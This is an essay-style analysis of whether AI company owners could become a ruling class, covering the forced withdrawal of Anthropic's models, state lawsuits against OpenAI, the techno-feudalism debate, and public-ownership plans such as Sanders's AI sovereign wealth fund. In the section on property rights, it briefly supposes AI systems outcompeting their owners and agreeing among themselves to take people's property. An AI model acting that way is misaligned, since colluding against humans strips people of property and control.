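Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested how X's choice of posts affects its users in a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. For seven weeks, nearly 5,000 Americans saw posts either in chronological order or as picked by X's algorithm. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Switching it off did not move people back, perhaps because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.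 The algorithm did not change which party people identified with. The experiment could not determine whether anyone at X intended the effect, since an algorithm that only promotes whatever holds people's attention might have produced it too.

Readers can leave a newspaper more easily. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*. When he stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris in October 2024, more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled within days. He did not reverse the decision, and a few months later he narrowed the range of views on the paper's opinion pages.

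Platform owners have also given way to the government. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison before the 2024 election. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, which Trump's supporters disliked, and agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Musk's ownership of X and his spending of about $290 million on the 2024 elections gained him a government post for a few months, but not the power to block a budget bill he opposed. When he quarrelled with Trump over the bill in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and the bill passed.

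### The forced withdrawal of two models

The US government used its power over AI companies most directly in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in late May, withdraw its two most advanced models. It did so using export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

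An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice to release models, even though the order calls the system voluntary.

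A government department took a leading company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, and the company complied. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI owners already rule, but it shows the power of the state rather than the power of the public. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, and in early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing system. Voters could not judge whether officials had acted against a real danger or against a company they were already fighting in court. The same power would let a president reward owners who supported him and punish those who did not. Voters could have some say over it by electing a different president, but only if they knew how the current one had used it.

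### Lawsuits by the states

Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are closer to the voters, who elect them directly in 43 states. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the states win, the courts could make OpenAI pay or change its product, but the company's ownership would stay the same.

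An earlier intervention did affect who controls OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed a reorganisation that would have ended its non-profit's control. Former employees, charities and academics campaigned against it, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the non-profit's assets. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) says that the non-profit alone will appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares.

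Public pressure and state power worked together. The campaigners could not have stopped OpenAI without the attorneys general, who face elections and had received the campaigners' letters. But the campaigners did not get everything they wanted. The agreement let investors hold ordinary shares, with no limit on returns. Its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, apparently because the state feared the company might leave.

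### Local resistance to data centres

Ordinary people's influence on AI companies has been clearest in decisions about where to build data centres. These buildings need land, water and a lot of electricity, and in many places local officials can refuse permission for them. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, counted $64 billion in American projects that local groups had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Microsoft dropped a plan to build a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. The next month, Georgia voters who were angry about their electricity bills removed two members of the commission that regulates power companies, after a campaign in which data centres played a large part.

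Marciniak gives examples from other countries. In Chile, an environmental court ruled that the assessment of a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a dry district of Santiago, had to take climate change into account. Google said it would start again with a design that used far less water. The case began with residents, so it shows some popular power. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the conditions for connecting data centres to the grid because their demand was straining it, which is better evidence of state power.

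A town that refused a data centre in 2025 was withholding land and consent rather than labour, so it would still have this leverage under full automation if its elections and courts kept their force. But a company can often go elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project called Project Blue, and the developer went ahead outside the city limits with a cooling system that needed less water. To limit total computing power, many places would have to refuse at once, and some want the tax revenue. Even successful campaigns have mostly changed a data centre's location, its water use or who pays for its electricity, while the same people still run the models inside it.

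## Whether AI owners would be a feudal aristocracy, 2020–2026

No shareholder can outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Many critics compare people with this kind of control to medieval lords. The comparison became popular around 2020, when most critics applied it to search engines, shopping sites and ride-hailing apps rather than AI.

### What feudalism was

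Early medieval kings collected too little tax to pay an army, so a king would instead grant a warrior an estate, called a fief, and the warrior became his vassal and owed him military service. Over time fiefs became hereditary, and so did noble rank. A lord had his own armed followers and his own court, which settled disputes over land, debts and minor injuries on his estate. Many of the peasants there were serfs. They worked part of the time on the lord's fields in return for plots of their own, and they could not leave without his permission. Unlike a slave owner, the lord usually could not sell them apart from the land.

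Many medieval historians doubt that these parts ever formed a system. In *The Tyranny of a Construct*, Brown (1974) complained that scholars defined feudalism in incompatible ways and overlooked evidence that did not fit. She quoted the legal historian F. W. Maitland, who joked in the 1880s that England's feudal system had reached perfection in the mid-eighteenth century, when scholars were writing about it. In 1994 Susan Reynolds argued that the law of fiefs and vassals was largely the work of later lawyers.

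The economist Koyama writes in *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* that "feudalism" had become a swear word at some conferences by 2009, but still uses the term for Europe between about 1000 and 1300. *Feudal political economy* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) describes a world in which every member of the elite commands both wealth and soldiers.

### Kotkin, Durand, Varoufakis and Dean

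Writers who call technology companies feudal mean different things by the word. The urban theorist Joel Kotkin uses it to mean a rigid class structure. His book *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020) describes a few oligarchs at the top, a "clerisy" of academics, officials and journalists who support them, and a middle class with shrinking chances of rising. In an October 2026 article for spiked, he adds that the leading technology companies are more powerful than any state except China, and that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. If these figures compare a company's market value with a country's yearly output, they compare the price of an asset with a year's income. Italy can also tax and imprison people, which the companies cannot do. Kotkin also quotes a former head of a Californian business group who thinks that technology executives "fear their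 employees", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the executives are all-powerful.

The French economist Cédric Durand uses "feudalism" to describe a way of making money. In *Techno-féodalisme* (2020), he argued that big technology companies get a growing share of their income from rent. They own patents and copyrights, run the systems that whole supply chains depend on, and hold data that nobody else has. Their software can also serve more customers at little extra cost, while a supplier of physical goods has to build another factory. *Scouting capital's frontiers* (Durand, 2022) compares the resulting income to a road toll or the dues peasants owed their lord.

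Varoufakis (2023), an economist who was briefly Greece's finance minister, goes further in *Technofeudalism*. He argues that a new form of capital has already killed capitalism. This "cloud capital" is the network of machines and software that shapes what people see and buy. A trader on Amazon pays for access to customers, and Amazon's software determines which of them see the goods. Varoufakis therefore regards Amazon as a private estate rather than a market, and the traders as its vassals. He calls people who post on social networks without pay "cloud serfs".

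Jodi Dean, an American political theorist, focuses mainly on domination. Lovink (2024), in *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink*, quotes a 2020 essay in which she argued that force and expropriation had become too important to keep pretending that workers and employers meet as equals. Her main example in New Left Review's *Same As It Ever Was?* is Uber. Its drivers own their cars, much as peasants owned their tools, but they cannot reach passengers without the app. Uber takes a share of every fare on terms they cannot negotiate, and many have to keep driving to pay off their car loans. Dean also argues that companies practise a private form of law when their contracts send disputes to arbitrators instead of public courts.

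All these lords still need people to drive, sell, post or click. The theories therefore say little about owners who could do without them.

### Morozov's reply

Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), replies that the technology companies are ordinary capitalists. A feudal lord took part of the harvest by custom or force and had little reason to improve farming, whereas a capitalist faces competitors and so has to keep investing. Alphabet's spending on research and development rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov doubts that companies able to live on rent alone would spend so much. Google does not own the web pages it searches, and a rival with enough money could build its own index.

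Morozov also cites Karl Marx, who held that a company with no workers would still earn capitalist profit, not rent. By that reasoning, full automation would not turn AI owners into feudal lords. His other objection is that talk of feudalism suggests a weak state, although American military spending did a great deal to build Silicon Valley.

Durand answers that the companies invest to reach a position where they can charge a toll. Among American companies, profits at the 90th percentile were 2.1 times the median in the 1970s and more than six times by 2017. He concedes that dominant companies can fall, as MySpace did when Facebook overtook it, and that it "remains empirically uncertain" whether capitalism has given way to something else. Dean answers that Uber was engaged in conquest rather than competition when it spent its investors' billions on cheap rides and payments to drivers so that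 it could raise its fees once established in a city.

The AI companies of 2026 fit Morozov's description better than Durand's. They have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computers, and competition has cut the price of a given level of AI ability to a small fraction of what it was. Dean's account would fit if low prices drove out rivals and the surviving companies then raised prices. But capitalists can dominate a state as well as lords can, so classifying AI owners as one or the other does not determine whether they will govern.

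### AI owners and medieval lords

| Part of feudalism | AI owners in 2026 | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Land in return for service | No | Unlikely |
| Private courts | Partly, through contracts | Possible |
| Private armed force | No | Possible |
| Hereditary rank | Heirs inherit wealth but no legal rank | Possible |
| Peasants bound to a lord | Weakly, through debt or the trouble of switching | Unlikely |

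Kings granted fiefs because they needed knights and could not pay them. Modern governments pay soldiers out of taxes, and companies pay suppliers in money or shares. Under full automation, a ruler might still reward supporters with data centres, but machines would do the fighting, so the ruler would need the supporters' service much less.

The parallel with private courts is closer. An AI company can close a customer's account under rules it wrote itself. But public courts can overrule a company's contracts. In February 2021 Britain's Supreme Court decided that a group of Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, although their contracts treated them as independent businesses. An English serf, by contrast, generally could not sue his lord in the king's courts over his land. If people came to depend on one AI provider for their income and daily needs, losing an account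 could be as serious as banishment, and they would need public courts far more.

The largest difference between AI owners and feudal aristocrats is armed force. The rebel barons of 1215 occupied London before King John accepted Magna Carta. Anthropic had lawyers but no army, and it withdrew its two best models when the Commerce Department told it to. Kotkin's comparison of technology owners with those barons therefore fails for now. A company that could build large numbers of robots might arm them, but it would have to do so before the state noticed or with the state's consent.

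Most of the people who control AI companies made their own fortunes, and their children will inherit no legal privileges. French nobles before 1789, by contrast, were exempt by birth from the main direct tax. Control of a company does not always pass to heirs either. For example, the share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority lapses when too few of them remain.

Lords tied serfs to the land because they needed their work, and this need gave serfs some leverage. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348–49. Lords then had to compete for workers, despite a law meant to hold down wages, and serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500. Scarce labor did not always help peasants, since lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom in the following centuries. But a lord still lost a worker when a serf ran away. Under full automation, an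 owner would lose nothing when people left and would have no reason to stop them. AI owners would thus be less like feudal lords, and everyone else could have less bargaining power than serfs had.

### Why Europe's landowners lost power

If AI owners did become a ruling class, they might not remain one. Before the industrial revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land, controlled most governments and had the money to build factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominant position almost everywhere. Beren Millidge, whose comparison Kulveit and colleagues cite, uses this history in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* against the hope that people could live indefinitely as the owners of an economy run by AI. He gives three reasons for the aristocrats' decline:

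- The main source of wealth changed. Factories could grow much faster than farms, so an industrialist who started with a small loan could overtake a duke by reinvesting the profits.
- Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything. Most growth came from new companies, which were hard to identify in advance. An index fund today has the same problem, because it holds established companies and misses most start-ups.
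- Even a monopolist cannot collect all the gains. Suppose the only supplier of AI charges $60 for a service that is worth $100 to one customer and $65 to another. The customers keep gains of $40 and $5, which they can invest. To take everything, the supplier would have to know what the service was worth to each of them, and this is hardest to judge when the economy is changing fast.

Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. The Duke of Westminster's family owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. But a family can keep its fortune and still lose power. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the House of Lords, and the duke has no more votes than his tenants. The aristocracy's decline was also slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people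 until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills.

In this comparison, AI owners resemble the industrialists because they own the new source of wealth, while the owners of offices and older businesses resemble the dukes. Millidge's first two reasons apply to AI owners only if the source of wealth changes again, perhaps from models to energy or to something nobody has invented. AI that speeds up invention would make such changes more frequent.

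Landowners also lost power because others forced them to give it up. From 1879 Irish tenants withheld rent and refused to deal with landlords' agents, and the British government later lent tenants the money to buy their farms. AI owners could lose power too if industrial change by itself weakened the aristocracy. But if the aristocracy fell mainly because it needed its tenants, workers and soldiers, full automation would protect AI owners from that pressure.

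### Whether owners could keep their property

AI itself might displace the owners. Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing inequality assumes that people will keep owning nearly all capital and that the law will protect their claims to it. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely once AI systems far surpass their owners. The best investors among the systems would gradually accumulate most property if the law let them own it. Without that right, AI systems would find it hard to trade and make contracts. They might also agree to take people's property while respecting one another's.

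Property rights protect owners only if whoever holds power is willing to enforce them. Mowshowitz observes that wealthy groups without power have often lost their property. In 1290, for example, Edward I expelled England's Jews and seized their houses and the debts that Christians owed them.

A reader of Millidge's essay gave the best reply to this argument. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, they would be like a group of mill owners and workers in the industrial revolution who were wholly devoted to enriching the aristocracy. With such a group, the aristocrats would have kept their share of the economy however much it changed. How long AI owners could keep their position therefore depends on whether developers can make very capable AI reliably obedient. An AI company that did this would also remove the main threat to its owners.

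Voters could also threaten the owners. Mowshowitz expects that a working democracy would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes, but he doubts that voters would stay in control once they had neither economic nor military power. He worries about great wealth turning into power, not about inequality as such. He would happily accept others owning galaxies if he and his family were rich, healthy and safe.

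### Social mobility

An aristocracy lasts longer if outsiders cannot join it and members seldom drop out. In the United States, many people have become rich through well-paid work. Milanović and Gilman call the roughly 3% of Americans who are rich in both pay and capital "homoploutic". In Mexico the share is less than 1%, because well-paid doctors and lawyers there seldom own enough to be among the top capitalists, and the largest owners do not work for wages.

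The American group has grown since the early 1980s. Income inequality has risen over the same period, and Milanović and Gilman say mobility between generations has fallen. Whether it has fallen depends on how it is measured. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that young Americans had about the same chance of rising in the income ranking, relative to their parents, as people born in the 1970s. Even if mobility did fall, the timing alone does not show that the merging of high pay and capital caused it.

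AI could break the link between high pay and owning capital. Suppose a surgeon saves $100,000 a year and earns a 5% return after inflation. After 20 years she has about $3.3 million, which brings in $165,000 a year. If AI takes over her job after five years, she has about $550,000, which brings in less than $28,000 a year. Someone who inherited $3.3 million would still receive $165,000 a year. The summary of the essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), predicts the end of a forty-year period in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the income from capital.

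So far, AI has helped some workers catch up with others. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, described in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026), an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. In a separate experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. But Leigh expects owners of capital to gain most, and warns that a few providers of leading models could become toll roads for the whole economy. That could make it harder for workers to become owners.

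Family advantages can persist for centuries even without titles. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare surnames at Oxford and Cambridge back to 1170 and estimated that between 70% and 90% of a family's advantage in status passes to the next generation. The usual estimates, which compare parents with their children, are between 20% and 60%. At 80%, a third of the advantage remains after five generations, but at 40% only 1% remains. Other economists dispute the surname method. Both sets of figures come from economies in which talented outsiders could earn their way up and incompetent heirs could lose money. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to weaken both processes.

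Mowshowitz points out that AI able to run the whole economy would probably also cure ageing, so the first owners might never die. Ranks would then be permanent without being hereditary, and an inheritance tax would raise almost nothing.

### Automated enforcement

Many aristocracies fell when their soldiers deserted them. In July 1789, men from the French Guards, a royal regiment, helped a Paris crowd capture the Bastille, and within a month the National Assembly announced the end of feudal rights. *The Great Compression* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove this danger and could make a "neo-feudal" order of AI owners uniquely stable. The paper assumes that owners would control these weapons, but in 2026 states control them.

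AI owners could still fight one another even if their machines obeyed them. In Desierto and Koyama's model of medieval Europe, lords form alliances that nobody can enforce, and any lord can leave peacefully or by force. Depending on the conditions, the realm either unites under one ruler or stays divided. AI owners with private armies would be in much the same position. A war between the owners could kill other people or give them a chance to regain some influence.

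A regime with rival powers can still be stable. The political scientists Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, whose work Koyama describes, compared how long rulers reigned in western Europe and the Islamic Middle East. Reigns were similarly short in both regions until the tenth century, then grew longer in western Europe, partly because fewer kings were overthrown. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to the growing power of landowners who supplied the king's troops. Several armed AI owners might likewise reach a lasting balance. But medieval kings had to share power because they could not raise an army without their lords. An AI owner or a president who could build enough machines alone would not have to share power, and the result would be closer to a monarchy than to an aristocracy.

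## Proposals to spread the ownership of AI, 2020–2026

Most plans to prevent rule by AI owners would give the public some of what the owners have: income, shares, votes or the use of AI itself. Meade and Rawls wanted to spread property because it brings independence as well as money. Many recent plans would provide only money, which reduces poverty but does not by itself make rulers listen to the public.

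### Promises and plans from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. Companies would sign early, while nobody knew which would succeed and the promise cost almost nothing. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion a year and a company made $2 trillion in profit, it would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion, or about a tenth of its profits in all.

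The clause would transfer income but leave the owners with all their shares and votes. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything more for its non-profit. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave the non-profit shares instead. Those shares may turn out to be worth more than the promised profits, but the change shows that a company can renegotiate such a promise before it has paid anything.

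Sam Altman went further in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give 2.5% of their value in shares to an American Equity Fund, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. He estimated that within a decade every adult would receive about $13,500 a year from the fund in cash and shares. If people kept all the shares, they would own half of every large company after about 27 years, though many would presumably sell them to pay their bills. Altman worried that voters would keep raising the tax, so he suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the range of rates. An amendment with a minimum rate would also stop a government from abolishing the payments.

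In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, sell it or give it away. People could use their share to run a business or a political campaign. But the computers would stay in the AI company's data centre, and the company could cut people off.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would hold assets for all citizens, including those who own no shares. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) reported that Altman's version of public ownership would not give the public seats on company boards.

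Dario Amodei published his own policy essay in June. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Taxes on AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Amodei also mentioned "universal capital accounts", which would give people assets. If those accounts held ordinary investment funds, the funds' managers would usually cast the shareholder votes.

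### Sanders's plan to take half of the AI companies

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including makers of AI chips, owners of data centres and builders of advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

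Each company would pay a tax of half its equity, in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. An investor who owned ten shares would still have ten, but they would represent 5% of the company instead of 10%.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the public an equal number. Private shareholders would provide all the new money but own only half of what it bought, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares.

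The public would receive the same mix of shares as already exists, including those with extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 60% to 30%, other private shareholders would have 20%, and the public fund would have 50%. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and it could win a vote with the support of almost any other shareholder. Anthropic's founders hold their majority through a single share, so the company would presumably have to issue a second such share.

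A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. The members would include representatives of labour and national security and experts in AI, privacy and the management of large funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. Each would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The fund's representatives on company boards could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit from other shareholders.

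### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a year

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since a 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. But this would use the whole payout, and the bill also lists health care, education and housing among the uses for the money. Paying everyone $1,500 a month would require a fund almost 18 times as large.

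The source of the cash is less clear. Sanders told reporters that it would come from company dividends, Roll Call reported, but he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the public, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology companies reinvest most of their profits and that a 5% dividend is roughly ten times what they usually pay. At the usual rate, each American would get about $100 a year. The fund could not sell shares to make up the difference, because the bill bars payouts that require a sale. Selling 5% of its holding every year would also reduce the fund's voting power, cutting its stake from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Cameron concludes that a government cannot keep using the same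 shares for both control and income. This is true of companies that reinvest everything, but not of mature, profitable ones. Norway's government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and receives large dividends without giving up control.

The $7 trillion value is also uncertain, because investors might pay much less for companies whose largest shareholder had a legal duty to pursue other goals. Sanders says the public could not lose money if share prices collapsed, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

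### Where the bill stands

The bill went to a Senate committee the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Roll Call considered passage unlikely under Republican control.

In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The wording of such questions can change the answers, and most respondents had probably not heard the case against the plan. If support lasted and Congress still didn't act on the bill for years, that would be some evidence of political helplessness, but a six-month delay is not.

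### The Trump administration's smaller stakes

President Trump has also suggested public ownership of AI companies. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", Roll Call reported. His advisers disagreed about the method. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund.

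The sums under discussion were much smaller than in Sanders's plan. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is about $175 for each American, or less than $9 a year if the government paid out 5% of that each year. In July newspapers reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. Altman disputed the reports' accuracy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Cameron quotes Trump telling TIME in October that he "might" take such stakes.

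Newsday (2026) reported that Sanders thinks Trump and Altman may hope to "buy off the public" with a small share of the profits. Vice President JD Vance has a similar objection to Sanders's annual payments, which he thinks make poor people subservient to the rich. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* describes Vance's alternative, "pre-distribution", which would give workers more power to bargain with employers. Rawls also wanted to change who had power before the market distributed income. But stronger collective bargaining would help only while employers needed workers, so it would stop working under full automation.

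### What Alaska's and Norway's funds do

Alaska has paid residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982, from a fund now worth over $89 billion. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payments, and Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to a dividend that the legislature had not approved. The payment was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

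Alaskans care a good deal about the dividend. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore it in full, but the legislature refused to pay that much. No government has abolished it in more than forty years. Its survival seems to depend on voters' ability to punish politicians, so a dividend cannot replace that ability.

Norway's fund pays no individual dividends. The government spends about 3% of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget. The central bank manages the money under rules set by elected politicians, invests all of it abroad, and normally may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. These limits prevent the government from using the fund to run Norwegian companies. Sanders's fund would instead control half the votes in some of the most powerful American companies.

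Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees another difference. He argues that Alaska and Norway saved money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders answers that the public has a claim on AI because companies built it from the writing and research of millions of people. Even if Congress accepted that argument, courts would still have to decide whether the government could take half of a company as a tax or must compensate its owners.

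In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would receive part of AI companies' gains when the state supplied them with money, data or infrastructure. The companies need electricity grid connections, so the government has something to bargain with. In July Britain's energy regulator said another 315 data-centre projects had applied for them. Byrne also cites a King's College London poll from May, in which 65% of the British public expected the benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly.

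### Taxes on the use of AI

A fund made up of American shares would pay nothing to most of the world's people. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax that each country could collect on AI use within its borders. If the rate was 10% and a customer bought $1 of tokens, the AI company would owe that customer's government 10 cents.

The computing company that runs the AI would check how many tokens the AI company had sold. If the computing company could not count them reliably, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. People who ran a downloaded model on their own computers would be much harder to tax.

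The token tax would apply only to final customers, because taxing AI that businesses use to produce something else would discourage investment. A law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore not pay it. The government would need another tax, perhaps on what such businesses sell, to collect much revenue from the automation of work.

### Trammell and Patel's global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want to tax capital itself, at higher rates for richer people, and in every country so that owners have nowhere to move it. They consider this "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Albrecht objects that as long as labour matters, much of the cost would fall on workers. People save less when they earn too little on their savings after tax, so companies have fewer machines, and each worker produces and earns less.

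A tax on profits could leave workers worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Suppose savers require a 4% annual return after tax and machines lose 6% of their value each year. Without the tax, people add machines until another $100 machine would earn only $10 a year. If the government takes half of the profit left after wear and tear, that machine has to earn $14, because it loses $6 in value and savers need $8 before tax to keep $4. In a standard model with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a capital share of 35%, the economy ends up with 40% less capital and 17% lower wages. If the country produced 100 before the tax, workers lose about 11 in wages and the government collects about 8.

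A global tax would stop capital from moving to another country, but Albrecht replies that people could still avoid it by saving less. Trammell and Patel's stronger answer is that they propose the tax for an economy in which labour earns almost nothing, so there would be few wages left for it to lower.

Their forecast also implies that governments could tax capital without stopping its growth. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on machines always exceeds the return savers require. If savers wanted at least 4%, and robots returned 10% after wear and tear no matter how many were built, a 50% tax would leave savers with 5%. They would keep building robots, though more slowly.

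The tax therefore does less harm to workers as they lose political leverage, so voters who waited until it no longer hurt wages might be unable to pass it. They could instead pass a law now that raises the rate automatically as labour's share of income falls, though a later government could repeal it. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion of taxing consumption or land. A land tax has the advantage that owners cannot respond by producing less land.

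Albrecht's objection applies only partly to Sanders's plan. The first transfer would take shares in existing companies and would not remove the data centres they have already built. But the rule giving the public half of all later shares is closer to a continuing tax on investment, and investors might also fear that Congress would take more.

### Worker ownership

In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that people who lose their jobs to AI should own the machines that replaced them. He thinks retraining and benefits treat job loss as a misfortune to manage and don't change who owns capital.

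It is hard to say which machines those would be. A paralegal might lose her job to a model that her firm rents from Anthropic, which runs it on Amazon's computers. Shares in her old firm would be worth little if most of the savings from replacing her went to its clients or its AI supplier. Employee ownership of AI companies would not help her, because the shares would go to those companies' employees.

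Sweden once considered a broader version. In 1976 its trade union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that would have required large companies to issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to union-run funds. The funds would eventually have controlled the companies. Business owners campaigned hard against the plan, and parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983. A new government abolished it after the 1991 election. Swedish unions were then among the strongest in the world, so workers with less bargaining power would probably find it even harder to win such a plan.

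### Payments and political leverage

Whether these plans would give people political leverage depends on who could end the benefit and who would vote any shares.

| Plan | Who could end the benefit | Who would vote the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company, unless a court enforced its promise | Existing shareholders |
| American Equity Fund | Congress, unless the constitution prevented it | Citizens who kept their shares, if the shares had votes |
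| Universal basic compute | Whoever ran the computers | Existing shareholders |
| Basic income paid for by taxes on AI or capital | The governments that collected the taxes | Existing shareholders |
| Sanders's fund | Congress | Seven commissioners |
| Meidner's plan | Parliament | Unions |

A regular income can give people some bargaining power while the economy still needs their labor, because workers with money to live on can strike for longer. Under full automation, a basic income would protect people from poverty only as long as whoever paid it was willing to continue or voters could compel them to.

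Votes in AI companies give people power that does not depend on their usefulness as workers. Someone who helps choose a company's directors can influence what its AI does, including whether it helps a government watch or suppress people. But under Sanders's plan the commissioners would have this power, and citizens could influence them only through elections.

### The danger of a government that owns AI

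A public fund could take power from AI owners and give it to whoever ran the state. A president who controlled both the army and half the votes in the AI companies would be harder to resist than either a president with only the army or the companies alone.

The government's existing investments are not reassuring. When it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it gave up the right to reclaim an earlier grant or to share in profits from it, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares the following March. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. The government also owns parts of private companies that publish no securities filings, so the public cannot easily see what it holds. In *How Public Equity Can Promote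 a Revived American Democracy*, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) defend public ownership but criticize the administration for acquiring its stakes with little or no public debate.

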